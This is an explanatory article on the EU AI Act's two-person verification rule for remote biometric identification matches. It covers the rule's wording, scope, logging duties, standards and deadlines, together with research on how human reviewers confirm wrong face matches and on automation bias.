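# The two-person check on biometric identification matches in the EU AI Act

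## What the rule requires and which systems it covers

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a small number of uses and attaches detailed duties to a longer list of high-risk ones. The high-risk uses include remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their face, voice or other biometric data with a reference database. Article 14 requires human oversight of every high-risk system, and its fifth paragraph adds the two-person rule for remote biometric identification alone. Under this rule, nobody may act on the system's result until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The paragraph also contains an exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where Union or national law considers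 the rule disproportionate.

*Recital 73*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies the rule on the grounds that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person identified. For example, the police may question someone who merely resembles a burglar.

### From camera image to action

Suppose fighting breaks out at a football stadium and the club wants to know who took part. This example, with a little detail added, comes from *Biometrics*, a list of examples on the European Commission's help site for the Act.

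Cameras have recorded the crowd. An operator picks a frame that shows one of the fighters and feeds the face, called the probe, into the identification software. The software turns the face into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers stored for each person in the reference database. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the system reports a match if a score passes a preset threshold.

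A match means only that two images are similar enough to meet a set threshold. If the images show different people, the match is false. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more genuine offenders, and no setting eliminates both errors.

Two reviewers, the people who check a match before anyone acts on it, then each compare the stadium image with the database photograph and judge whether they show the same person. The club may ban the supporter or pass on the name only if both reviewers confirm the match.

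Identification differs from one-to-one verification, in which a system compares a person with a single claimed identity, as when a phone checks its owner's face. The difference matters because, at any given error rate, more comparisons produce more false matches. If software wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons, a stranger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of unlocking a phone in one attempt. But if the same software searches a database of 100,000 people for someone who is not in it, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63%, assuming the comparisons are independent. Checking a crowd of 20,000 faces against a watchlist of 500 takes ten million comparisons and would produce about 100 false matches. The error rate in these examples is invented, and real rates depend heavily on the software and the images.

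The Act uses "verification" for two unrelated things. One-to-one verification, which a machine performs, lies outside the two-person rule. The "separate verification" in Article 14(5) is a check that people carry out after a machine has searched a database.

### The wording of Article 14(5)

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, contains the full text of the rule. The deployer may take no "action or decision" based on a match until two people have confirmed it. The deployer is the body that uses the system under its own authority, such as a police force, a football club or a shop.

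The rule therefore restricts what people do with a match. The software may search, score and raise alerts without anyone's approval. Because the rule includes the word "decision", it also applies when there is no physical contact, for example when a club enters a ban in its records.

The scope of "action" is less clear, because the Act doesn't define the word. Suppose a live camera system alerts a guard, who walks up to a passer-by and asks for identification. Read literally, the rule covers this request, because the guard acted on the match, so two people should have confirmed the match first. A deployer could argue that the identity check is part of verifying the match, since it's the quickest way to find out whether the system was right. The literal reading looks stronger, because being stopped over a false match is already a burden on the person. But under that reading, two reviewers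 would have to confirm the match before the person walks out of view.

The identification must then be "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". "Natural persons" means that an algorithm cannot serve as the second reviewer. "Verified and confirmed" suggests that each reviewer must examine the identification and conclude that it is correct. "Separately" must at least exclude two colleagues at one screen agreeing on a joint answer.

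It may not exclude much more than that. The paragraph does not prevent the second reviewer from seeing the first one's conclusion before giving their own. A blind check, in which a reviewer does not know what the previous reviewer concluded, would be stricter, and the choice between the two affects how many errors the second person is likely to catch. Someone who opens a file already marked "confirmed" and agrees with it has arguably verified the match separately, by performing a separate act. They may not have verified it independently, but the legislators did not use the word "independently".

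The rule also leaves a gap when reviewers disagree. If one reviewer confirms a match and another rejects it, the deployer must not act on it. But the paragraph requires confirmation by "at least two" people and does not ban asking a third. A deployer that kept asking until two people had confirmed the match could claim to have met the letter of the rule, though hardly its purpose.

Finally, both reviewers need "the necessary competence, training and authority". Authority presumably means that a reviewer can reject a match without being overruled, so a junior guard who must defer to the shift leader would not qualify. The Act doesn't specify training hours, a syllabus or a test of skill at comparing faces. The closest it comes to a syllabus is Article 14(4), which requires that the people overseeing any high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and decide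 to disregard it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. A short course could cover all of this without testing whether reviewers can tell similar-looking strangers apart.

### How the duty reaches the reviewers

Article 14(5) imposes the two-person check through the oversight measures in Article 14(3), rather than simply ordering deployers to appoint two reviewers. Those measures begin with the provider, the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out before the system goes on the market, or do both.

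For the two-person rule, a built-in measure might be software that keeps a match locked until two different users have logged in and confirmed it. Alternatively, the instructions might require the deployer to have two trained employees check each match. The Act allows either measure. The lock is harder to bypass, because staff in a busy control room would have to share passwords to get round it, whereas they can ignore instructions.

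Recital 73 lightens the rule further. The two people may come from one body or from several, so a small club could presumably use a reviewer at a security company. One of them may be the person operating the system. The requirement should not cause "unnecessary burden or delays", and it could be enough for the system to record the separate verifications automatically in its logs. A recital is not binding in the way an article is, but courts and authorities use recitals to interpret articles. Read together, the article and the recital appear to permit a minimal procedure in which the operator who ran the search and a colleague each click "confirm" and the system logs both clicks. This spares deployers extra paperwork, but both people must still compare the images, and nobody can tell from a log of clicks whether they did.

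Logging is a duty in its own right. Under Article 12(3), which the European Commission's *Article 12* page reproduces, a remote biometric identification system must at a minimum be able to record:

- when each use started and ended
- which reference database the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people involved in the verification under Article 14(5)

An inspector could use these records to find out who reviewed a match and question them. The minimum list does not include each reviewer's answer, the time they spent, or whether the second reviewer could see the first's conclusion. Providers may log more, but if they log only the minimum, an inspector cannot tell from the records whether the reviewers checked the match carefully.

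### Which systems the rule covers

The rule applies to the remote biometric identification systems listed in point 1(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Recital 17 explains this term more fully. The definition depends on what a system does, regardless of the technology or type of biometric data it uses. It covers both "real-time" systems, which work on live or near-live material, and "post" systems, which search recordings after a significant delay. It excludes one-to-one verification, on the ground that confirming a claimed identity is likely to have only a minor impact on fundamental rights compared with processing the data of large numbers of people without their active involvement.

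The European Commission's examples turn these criteria into cases.

| Use | Covered? | Deciding feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searching stadium footage after an incident to identify offenders | Yes | Visitors play no active part |
| Identifying a burglary suspect from a camera on private property | Yes | The place need not be open to the public |
| Finding public figures in a broadcaster's archive by face or voice | Yes | The system compares them with a reference database without their involvement |
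| Checking faces against a blacklist at the stadium entrance | No | People step in front of the system to get in |
| Unlocking a smartphone | No | Verification or access only |
| Comparing a driver's fingerprint with the one on their ID card at the roadside | No | One-to-one verification |
| Following a fleeing suspect across cameras by clothing colour and body outline | No | No biometric features |

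A facial recognition system at a stadium entrance compares each arriving face with a list of banned people. This is a database search, and false matches accumulate as they do when footage is searched afterwards. The European Commission nonetheless places the entrance system outside the definition of remote biometric identification because visitors must actively step in front of it. A supporter turned away at the gate by a false match would therefore get no second reviewer under Article 14(5), while a match wrongly made from the recording would be checked by two people. Recital 17's argument about minor impact doesn't fit the entrance system well, since it concerns systems that confirm who a person claims to be, and nobody at the gate is claiming to be a person on the list. The exclusion therefore rests entirely on visitors' "active involvement", and walking through the only gate is a fairly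 weak form of involvement.

If a producer wants to caption a politician whom the software has recognised in a broadcaster's archive footage, the literal text seems to require two confirmations, as it does for a burglary suspect, though a mistake will usually do far less harm. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks, but the number of confirmations does not vary with the risk.

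Classifying a biometric system as high-risk doesn't make its use lawful. The European Commission's list covers biometric systems only so far as other Union or national law permits them. If the deployer had no right to run a search, having two people check the match doesn't make the search lawful.

The list is not final either. It accompanies draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). The consultation ran until 23 July, and in September 2026 the Commission's help site still listed the guidelines as a draft awaiting formal adoption (European Commission, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*). The guidelines set out the Commission's interpretation, and the Commission may update the examples over time. For a stadium operator planning an entrance system,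 the exclusion is therefore likely rather than certain.

### Guidance and technical standards

There is little practical guidance so far on how to set up a two-person review. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, published one of the few official guides to Article 14. AESIA (2025) restates the two-person rule and then asks for a governance model with "a procedure ensuring the separate verification of two separate persons". It does not explain what the reviewers should see, in what order they should work or what happens when they disagree. The guide's worked examples concern welfare payments and an insulin pump.

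The Act does not distinguish between searching an entire population and comparing someone with a limited group selected in advance. AESIA's non-binding guide may mislead readers because it calls the first "identification" and the second "recognition", and places only identification under the Act's rules. A search of camera footage against a watchlist of 500 people uses a limited, preselected group, but under the Act it is still remote biometric identification if the people filmed take no active part. The guide does make one useful suggestion for high-risk systems in general, a "forced error mode" that presents deliberate mistakes to test whether the people overseeing a system trust it too much.

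More detail should come from European technical standards. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to conform to the corresponding requirements of the Act. The relevant draft used to be prEN 18229-1, which AESIA cites under the title "Logging, Transparency and Human Oversight". The drafters have since split it, and Part 1, the *AI trustworthiness framework* from CEN (the European Committee for Standardization), now covers only logging. CEN submitted Part 1 to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment, on 28 May 2026 and lists 30 May 2027 as its publication date. The draft's section on remote biometric identification has clauses that follow the four items in Article 12(3), including one on the people involved in review.

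Human oversight has moved to Part 3, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft on 7 August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. The table of contents that DIN released is directly relevant to the gaps in Article 14(5). Under remote biometric identification, it lists "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", the review process and its interface, "manual reviewer independence mechanisms", documentation, and the competence of reviewers. A separate clause covers testing for automation bias. If the final clauses match their headings, many providers will probably have to build a technical block on unreviewed identifications instead of relying on written instructions, and "separately" may come to mean something close to a blind check. But standards are voluntary, and a provider may show in some other way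 that it complies.

The final versions may arrive quickly and with known faults. In October 2025 CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, announced a temporary measure to speed up AI standards (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). After a positive enquiry, they can skip the formal vote and hold the comments over for the next version. As of October 2026 the EU had published only one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament, 2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

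### When the rule applies

The missing standards are one reason why nobody has to follow the two-person rule yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The logging duty in Article 12 starts on the same day. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14(5). The European Commission marks new and amended passages in its consolidated text, and Article 14 has none.

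Some existing systems have longer to comply. Article 111 of the Act as adopted in 2024 gave providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030, if the system was already in use before the high-risk rules began to apply. Other existing systems came under the rules only once their design changed significantly. The latest date, which the European Commission (2025) gave as 31 December 2030, is for components of the EU's own large databases that are in service before 2 August 2027. One such database is Eurodac, which holds the fingerprints of asylum seekers. These dates were all set before the Omnibus, so an authority that relies on one should check it against the amended article. If they still apply, a police force that buys a face-search system in early 2027 could use it for more than three years before Article 14(5) applies to it, whether or not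 its government invokes the exemption.

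## Why reviewers confirm wrong matches

The two-person rule depends on reviewers usually noticing when the software has picked the wrong person. This is hard because a search returns the faces in the database that look most like the person on camera. If that person isn't in the database, the top result is a stranger who resembles them, and a large database is likely to contain a closer lookalike than a small one.

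Software and people also tend to confuse the same faces. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) notes that both are more likely to mix up people of the same gender, age and race. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reports that the psychologists Carragher and Hancock found that human accuracy on a pair of faces tracked the software's similarity score. A reviewer will therefore seldom receive an obviously false match.

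Software benchmarks are a poor guide to how many false matches reviewers will face. In a 2014 test by NIST, the US standards institute, leading algorithms searched 1.6 million police mugshots and put the right person among the top ten results in 80% to 97% of cases. Algorithms have improved greatly since. More importantly, the test measured how often software finds someone who is in the database, but false matches often involve people who aren't in it.

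False matches also affect some ethnic groups more than others. Mueller and colleagues note that some systems perform worse on ethnic groups missing from their training data. Reviewers may add to the problem, since earlier research found that people compare faces of other ethnic groups less accurately than faces of their own.

An experiment in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) found the reverse, with accuracy of 52.3% for non-Caucasian faces and 48.1% for Caucasian ones. The researchers had not set out to test this, but they offer a plausible explanation. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had a much larger pool in which to find close Caucasian lookalikes. If that is right, a police database that over-represents one group would produce especially convincing false matches for members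 of that group, whatever the reviewer's ethnicity.

### Comparing unfamiliar faces

People recognise friends and relatives easily, which may be why they overestimate how well they can compare strangers. Professionals struggle too. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs.

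Checking the results of a database search is even harder. In the 2015 experiment, 24 passport officers, 7 specialist facial examiners and 48 untrained people each judged 180 lists. Each list showed a passport applicant above eight faces that commercial software had picked from a database of more than a million. Half the lists contained an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds per list to choose a face or say the applicant was absent.

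The officers were right 48.1% of the time and the untrained people 47.6%. Answering "absent" every time would have scored 50%. The examiners were right 69.1% of the time. They missed the applicant about as often as the others did but picked the wrong person much less often, and avoiding wrong picks is the skill a reviewer most needs under Article 14(5).

Two features of the test limit how far its results apply to the two-person rule. Participants had to choose among eight faces under time pressure, whereas a reviewer may have a single match and several minutes. The older photographs of adults had also been taken almost ten years earlier on average. On the other hand, the test used passport photographs, which are far better than most camera footage.

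Officers had worked at the passport office for anything from two months to 26 years, but length of service did not predict accuracy. Individual scores among the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%. The Act requires reviewers to have the "necessary competence", and a deployer might take years in a security job as proof of it. A test of face comparison would be better evidence. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023), seven "super-recognizers", people with exceptional natural ability, scored 76% on a test of this kind, against 46% for students.

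### How a reported match changes the answer

None of the participants so far had been told whether the software had found a match, but a reviewer under the two-person rule always knows that it has, because the match is the reason for the review.

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, tested the effect of such knowledge on students at the University of Kent. In each of three experiments, 30 participants judged 210 pairs of photographs. Only 15 pairs showed different people. Every pair had an on-screen label reading "same", "different" or "unresolved", and in the first two experiments a fifth of the labels were wrong.

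The second experiment comes closest to a reviewer's job, because the researchers warned participants that some labels were wrong and asked them to check each pair carefully. When a pair showed two different people, participants got 70% right with the correct label, 69% with "unresolved", and 48% with a wrong "same" label. Compared with "unresolved", the wrong label lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points, while the correct one raised it by only one.

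In the third experiment, the researchers built trust by giving feedback and showing no wrong labels for two-thirds of the session. When wrong labels then appeared, accuracy on different-person pairs was 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a correct one. The size of this gap is uncertain, since each participant saw only one wrongly labelled pair of this kind. Its direction is still worrying, because reviewers who work with good software will also go a long time without seeing it fail.

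A wrong label could distract reviewers from the faces and make them worse at telling people apart, or it could leave that ability intact and make them readier to say "match". Howard and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish between these explanations. They recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343, who judged 12 difficult pairs on paper. Some volunteers saw no prior verdict, while others saw one beside each pair and believed it came from a computer or from another person.

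The two measures come from signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology. Let H be the share of same-person pairs that people accept as a match, F the share of different-person pairs they accept, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The ability to tell faces apart is d′ = z(H) − z(F). The criterion, or how much resemblance people demand before they say "match", is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. People with a lower c are more willing to say "match".

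| Prior verdict | Same-person pairs accepted (H) | Different-person pairs accepted (F) | Ability (d′) | Criterion (c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The verdict clearly shifted the volunteers' criterion, and they required less resemblance to accept a match. Differences in ability were within the margin of error, so the experiment found no sign that volunteers had stopped looking properly at the faces. It made no difference whether they believed the verdict came from a computer or a person, although more of them said they distrusted identifications made by people. A second reviewer who can see the first one's answer may therefore be influenced in the same way.

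Suppose a system produces 100 false matches, as in the invented crowd search described earlier. At the volunteers' error rates, a reviewer would confirm about 19 of them with no prior verdict and about 25 after seeing "same". On these numbers, most wrong confirmations come from the difficulty of comparing strangers' faces, and automation bias adds about six. Automation bias accounted for a larger share in Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, where errors on different-person pairs rose from 31% to 52%. Neither experiment used professional reviewers, so the true share could lie outside this range.

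### When the software's advice helps

Seeing the software's verdict can make reviewers more accurate. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested 129 people in the United States on 78 pairs of faces. They saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds, gave a first answer, learned what a simulated recognition system had concluded and then gave a final answer. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Accuracy rose from 65.3% on the first answers to 78.9% on the final ones.

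Participants made 774 judgments on the six pairs the system got wrong. In 138 of these, they changed a correct first answer to agree with the system. But they also switched to the system's answer 1,513 times when it was right, so the advice corrected about eleven errors for each one it caused. People who had called their first answer a guess were the most likely to switch. Participants could no longer see the photographs when they decided whether to switch, so a reviewer who can return to the images might resist bad advice better.

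Even with this help, participants remained well below the 92.3% that the system achieved alone. They accepted some of its errors and overruled many of its correct answers. Carragher and Hancock had found the same pattern in five earlier experiments. These results don't directly justify removing reviewers under the two-person rule, because overall accuracy counts missed matches and false matches equally. Under Article 14(5), reviewers see only the matches that the software reports, and can only confirm or block them. A reviewer who wrongly overrules the software lets an offender go unidentified, which is harmful but doesn't put an innocent person under suspicion. Even a mediocre reviewer will stop some false matches, provided the deployer doesn't loosen the software's threshold on the assumption that people will catch the extra errors.

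Reviewers may miss a larger share of false matches when false matches are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people missed about a quarter of the pairs showing different people when such pairs made up half the test, and nearly half of them when they made up only 10%. Better software could therefore make reviewers less vigilant by making false matches rarer. A watchlist search of a large crowd might have the opposite effect, because most of its matches could be false and reviewers would get used to rejecting them.

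Mueller and colleagues gave Londoners the output of a real recognition system on 160 pairs, 16 of which showed different people. Participants were equally accurate whether they saw a similarity score or only a verdict of "match" or "mismatch", but the verdict alone made them more inclined to say "match" and overconfident on difficult pairs. The system made no errors on these pairs, so the experiments can't show which format helps people catch a false match.

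### Scores, case files and screen layout

Similarity scores affect reviewers' choices less than one might expect. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people an image of a robber and three candidates that software had supposedly found. None of the candidates was the robber. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the top score as the most similar to the robber, but they chose it about as often as the others. The faces scored 98, 90 and 84 received 34.5%, 31.8% and 33.6% of the identifications, respectively.

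Details about the candidates mattered more than the scores. In a second task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates different descriptions. One had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time of the robbery and one had served in the US Coast Guard. Of the participants who picked someone, 51.2% picked the man said to have committed similar crimes. The comparison with the scores isn't clean, because the first task used only white faces and the second only Black faces, while most participants were white. More strikingly, 74% of participants identified an innocent man in the first task and 57% did so in the second, even though they could answer "none of them".

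In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) also found that showing similarity percentages had no significant overall effect on the accuracy of 180 untrained participants, whether or not they were told to ignore the percentages. The test was modelled on SARI, the system Italian police use, which returns 50 candidates for each search. Screen layout did affect accuracy. When the target was missing from the list, participants wrongly picked someone 28% of the time if the faces appeared in a grid, and 41% of the time if they appeared four at a time.

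Poor images probably make all of this worse. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on an algorithm's decision when the faces wore masks. Reviewers would likewise rely more on the algorithm when offenders cover their faces.

### The duty to enable awareness

Article 14(4)(b) of the Act specifically addresses automation bias by obliging providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they see two main weaknesses in it (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025).

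The duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the provider, but it should fall on the deployer instead or as well. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer largely controls tiredness, workload, training and accountability, which also affect automation bias. A software company can't stop a football club from giving one guard 300 biometric matches to check on a Saturday afternoon. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26(2), which requires deployers to assign competent, trained and supported overseers, should be read as also requiring them to enable awareness. That reading is plausible, but a deployer could contest it because Article 26(2) doesn't mention automation bias.

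The duty is also hard to enforce, because a single decision rarely proves bias. A reviewer who confirms a lookalike may have been swayed by the software's verdict, or may have found the faces alike without its influence. In the experiments, people found the faces alike in 19% of different-person pairs when they had no verdict to follow. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine working conditions and records, such as time stamps that suggest hurried checks. However, the Act's minimum logging requirements don't include how long each reviewer took.

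Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not reduce it much. In their first experiment, Fysh and Bindemann told participants that some labels were wrong and that they should ignore all of them. Accuracy on pairs showing different people still fell from 69% with a correct label to 61% with a wrong one. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat Article 14(4)(b) as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. They argue that because the Act requires effective oversight, it requires measures that reduce the bias. They also want technical standards to refer to current research and to cover other biases, since a reviewer who overcompensates may reject correct matches.

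### Testing reviewers with known errors

Deployers can remove some of the pressure on reviewers. Stewart and Kukucka recommend withholding criminal records and other irrelevant details, and hiding scores at least until the reviewer has recorded a judgment. Any later change to that judgment is then visible. Deployers can't easily hide the match itself, because a reviewer who receives only reported matches knows what the software concluded. One way to address this is to mix in pairs that the software did not match, so that receiving a file no longer reveals the software's conclusion.

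Such pairs would also show whether the review works. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that people dispute the correct outcome of many overseen decisions, as when they disagree about whether a hiring process was fair. Face comparison mostly avoids this problem because whoever sets the test can know whether two photographs show the same person.

The "forced error mode" described by AESIA, the Spanish regulator, builds on this idea. AESIA suggests that the provider supply the function and that the deployer use it before launch and in training. It would restrict the mode to test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real one. However, reviewers who know they are being tested will probably take more care than on an ordinary shift. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into candidate lists during normal work, and Stewart and Kukucka propose adding the faces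 of people known to be innocent, such as lookalikes who had died before the crime. Either method would measure everyday performance, but the system would have to intercept a planted match before anyone acted on it.

A test of reviewers should plant false matches that are lookalikes from a real search, since random strangers would be too easy to reject. It should also include genuine matches, or a reviewer who rejects everything would get full marks. To isolate automation bias, the deployer should show reviewers comparable pairs with and without the software's verdict and compare their decisions.

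The main practical obstacle is the number of planted matches needed to measure a reviewer's error rate. If a reviewer correctly rejects all of 20 planted false matches, their true error rate could still be almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 5% takes about 60 planted matches with no mistakes. A small club may not review that many real matches in a year. It could reach the total sooner by pooling the results of all its reviewers, but a good average might then hide one person who confirms almost everything.

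## How much a second reviewer helps

A deployer can test its reviewers with known false matches to measure how often each reviewer wrongly confirms a match. Under the two-person rule, a false match gets through only if both reviewers confirm it, so the rule's value also depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic

Suppose each reviewer confirms a false match with probability p. If their errors are independent, both confirm it with probability p². If their errors are correlated, the probability is p² + r·p(1 − p), where r is the correlation. At r = 1, the reviewers always make the same mistakes.

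Here is an example with invented numbers. A system reports 19 matches, of which 10 are false and 9 are true. Each reviewer confirms a false match with probability 0.2 and rejects a true match with probability 0.1. The table shows the average outcome.

| Review | False matches left | True matches left | False share of what is left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| One reviewer | 2 | 8.1 | 20% |
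| Two reviewers, independent errors | 0.4 | 7.3 | 5% |
| Two reviewers, errors correlated by 0.5 | 1.2 | 7.7 | 13% |

Adding a second reviewer lowers the probability of confirming a false match by (1 − r)·p(1 − p). If the reviewers' errors are independent (r = 0), the second reviewer stops 1.6 of the 2 false matches that the first let through. At r = 0.5, the second reviewer stops 0.8 of them, and at r = 1, none.

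The second reviewer also blocks some true matches, because a mistaken rejection by either reviewer prevents an identification. In the example, an independent second reviewer blocks 0.8 true matches along with the 1.6 false ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the deployer does with a match. A club that fails to ban one troublemaker may get another chance at the next game, while failing to identify a violent attacker could lead to much greater harm.

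Reviewers who never communicate can still make correlated errors, because some faces are harder to tell apart than others. Suppose half the false matches are so obvious that nobody confirms them, and the other half are lookalikes that each reviewer confirms with probability 0.4. Each reviewer then confirms 20% of all false matches. Both reviewers confirm 16% of the lookalikes, or 8% of all false matches, which is twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is 0.25. A database search tends to select lookalikes, so a blind check can reduce the correlation but probably can't eliminate it.

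### Conferring, pooling and agreeing

Several experiments show that two people compare faces better than one, but none of them tested the procedure in Article 14(5).

Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, let students discuss each pair of photographs with a partner and give a joint answer. These students were more accurate than those working alone. Having an experimenter in the room didn't improve individual scores, which suggests that the discussion helped rather than the presence of another person.

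One possible explanation is that the weaker partner deferred to the stronger one. On a fairly easy test, the pairs scored 93.9% and their better members had scored 90.6% alone, a difference that could be due to chance. On a harder test, with photographs of male models, the pairs scored 86.7% and their better members had scored 80.6% alone. This gain was statistically significant, so the stronger partners seem to have benefited too.

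The weaker partners also did better when they worked alone afterwards. Students in a control group who never worked in pairs did not improve, whatever their initial ability, which suggests that the gain was not just the improvement expected from anyone picked out for a low first score. Discussing practice cases might therefore be an inexpensive way to train reviewers. In live cases, however, a joint answer would violate the requirement that the two people verify the match "separately".

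Reviewers may not need to discuss their answers anyway. Jeckeln, Noyes and colleagues (2020) compared pairs who conferred with pairs whose separate answers the researchers combined afterwards. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a participant rates a random pair of images of the same person as more alike than a random pair of images of different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Individuals averaged 0.86 and conferring pairs 0.91. Combining separate answers worked about as well as conferring. This is encouraging for the two-person rule, since keeping reviewers apart apparently loses little accuracy.

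Professionals also gain from pooling their judgments. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) had participants rate difficult pairs of face images from −3 (confident they showed different people) to +3 (confident they showed the same person). The researchers then averaged the ratings of participants who had not conferred. Among super-recognizers, the median AUC rose from 0.83 for one person to 0.98 for two, though only 13 took part.

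The reviewers' skill matters at least as much as having two of them. Averaging the judgments of two professionals trained to make quick comparisons for police leads gave a median of 0.93, the same as one forensic examiner with more extensive training. Averaging the judgments of ten students gave 0.88. A deployer might lose accuracy by replacing one excellent reviewer with two average ones, though the Act does not offer that choice.

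Averaging also differs from requiring both people to agree. Suppose one reviewer rates a match +3 and the other −1. The average is +1, which leans towards "same person", but under Article 14(5) the second reviewer's mild doubt blocks the match. Requiring agreement is therefore more cautious than averaging, and under the rule part of the accuracy gain in these studies would become fewer false matches and more rejected true ones.

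Kramer and Javorková (2025), in *Face matching as a majority*, found that following the majority was the best way to combine answers from more than two people in three face-matching tests. A deployer that asks a third person to decide when its two reviewers disagree is in effect using a majority vote. With the numbers in the example and independent errors, a majority of three would leave 1.0 false and 8.7 true matches, compared with 0.4 and 7.3 when the first two must agree. The majority does better than a single reviewer on both counts, but it lets through more than twice as many false matches as requiring two reviewers to agree.

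Phillips and colleagues also found that averaging one forensic examiner's rating with the score of the best algorithm, which dated from 2017, gave better results than averaging two examiners' ratings. The Act requires two natural persons, so a deployer couldn't replace the second reviewer with an algorithm, but it could add a second algorithm before the human review. Reusing the score from the software that reported the match would help much less, since every match that reaches the reviewers has already passed that software's threshold.

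### When each person relies on the other

Participants in the face-matching studies had no reason to leave the work to someone else. Results are less encouraging in research on monitoring automated systems, where a second person often adds little.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the set-up in detail. The 144 participants were students, not pilots. An automated aid prompted them to respond to gauges and map positions, but it gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events. The researchers told participants that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

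On average, participants followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding a second crew member, showing a "Verify" prompt on the screen and telling participants that they must check the aid all made no significant difference. Participants whose training explained automation bias followed fewer of the wrong instructions (2.59, against 3.84 after ordinary training), but they did not notice more of the events that the aid had missed.

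In the crew study, one member pressed all the buttons while the other assisted and worked through multiplication problems. The second person never had to give the separate verdict that Article 14(5) requires. The study is therefore better evidence against a weak form of the rule, in which one operator decides and a busy colleague approves the decision with little scrutiny.

One likely cause is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. *Lean back or lean in?* lists conditions that make it worse, and several fit match review closely. People loaf more when nobody can identify their individual contribution, when their partner performs well and when their work duplicates someone else's. A second reviewer's care makes a difference only if the first has made a mistake, and the first reviewer knows that a colleague will look at the match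 later.

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey) describes an experiment modelled on a chemical plant's control room, in which two people together checked the automation no more often than one person alone. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) tested whether accountability would change this. People who worked with a partner and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and together the two partners did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, each did about as well as someone working alone, and together they caught more failures than one person did.

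A loss of that size would nearly cancel the benefit of the second reviewer in the earlier example, where one reviewer working alone catches 80% of false matches and lets through 2 of the 10. If sharing the job cut each reviewer's rate by a quarter, to 60%, the two together would let through 1.6 if their errors were independent and 2.8 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The 25% comes from a different task, so the exact figures mean little, but the example shows that two less attentive reviewers can let through more false matches than one attentive reviewer.

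The order of work matters too. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022) in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the people in second position saw that their partner made almost no mistakes, they checked less often over time and then missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. A second reviewer who sees the same colleague correctly confirm hundreds of matches may well also start to check less and miss more errors.

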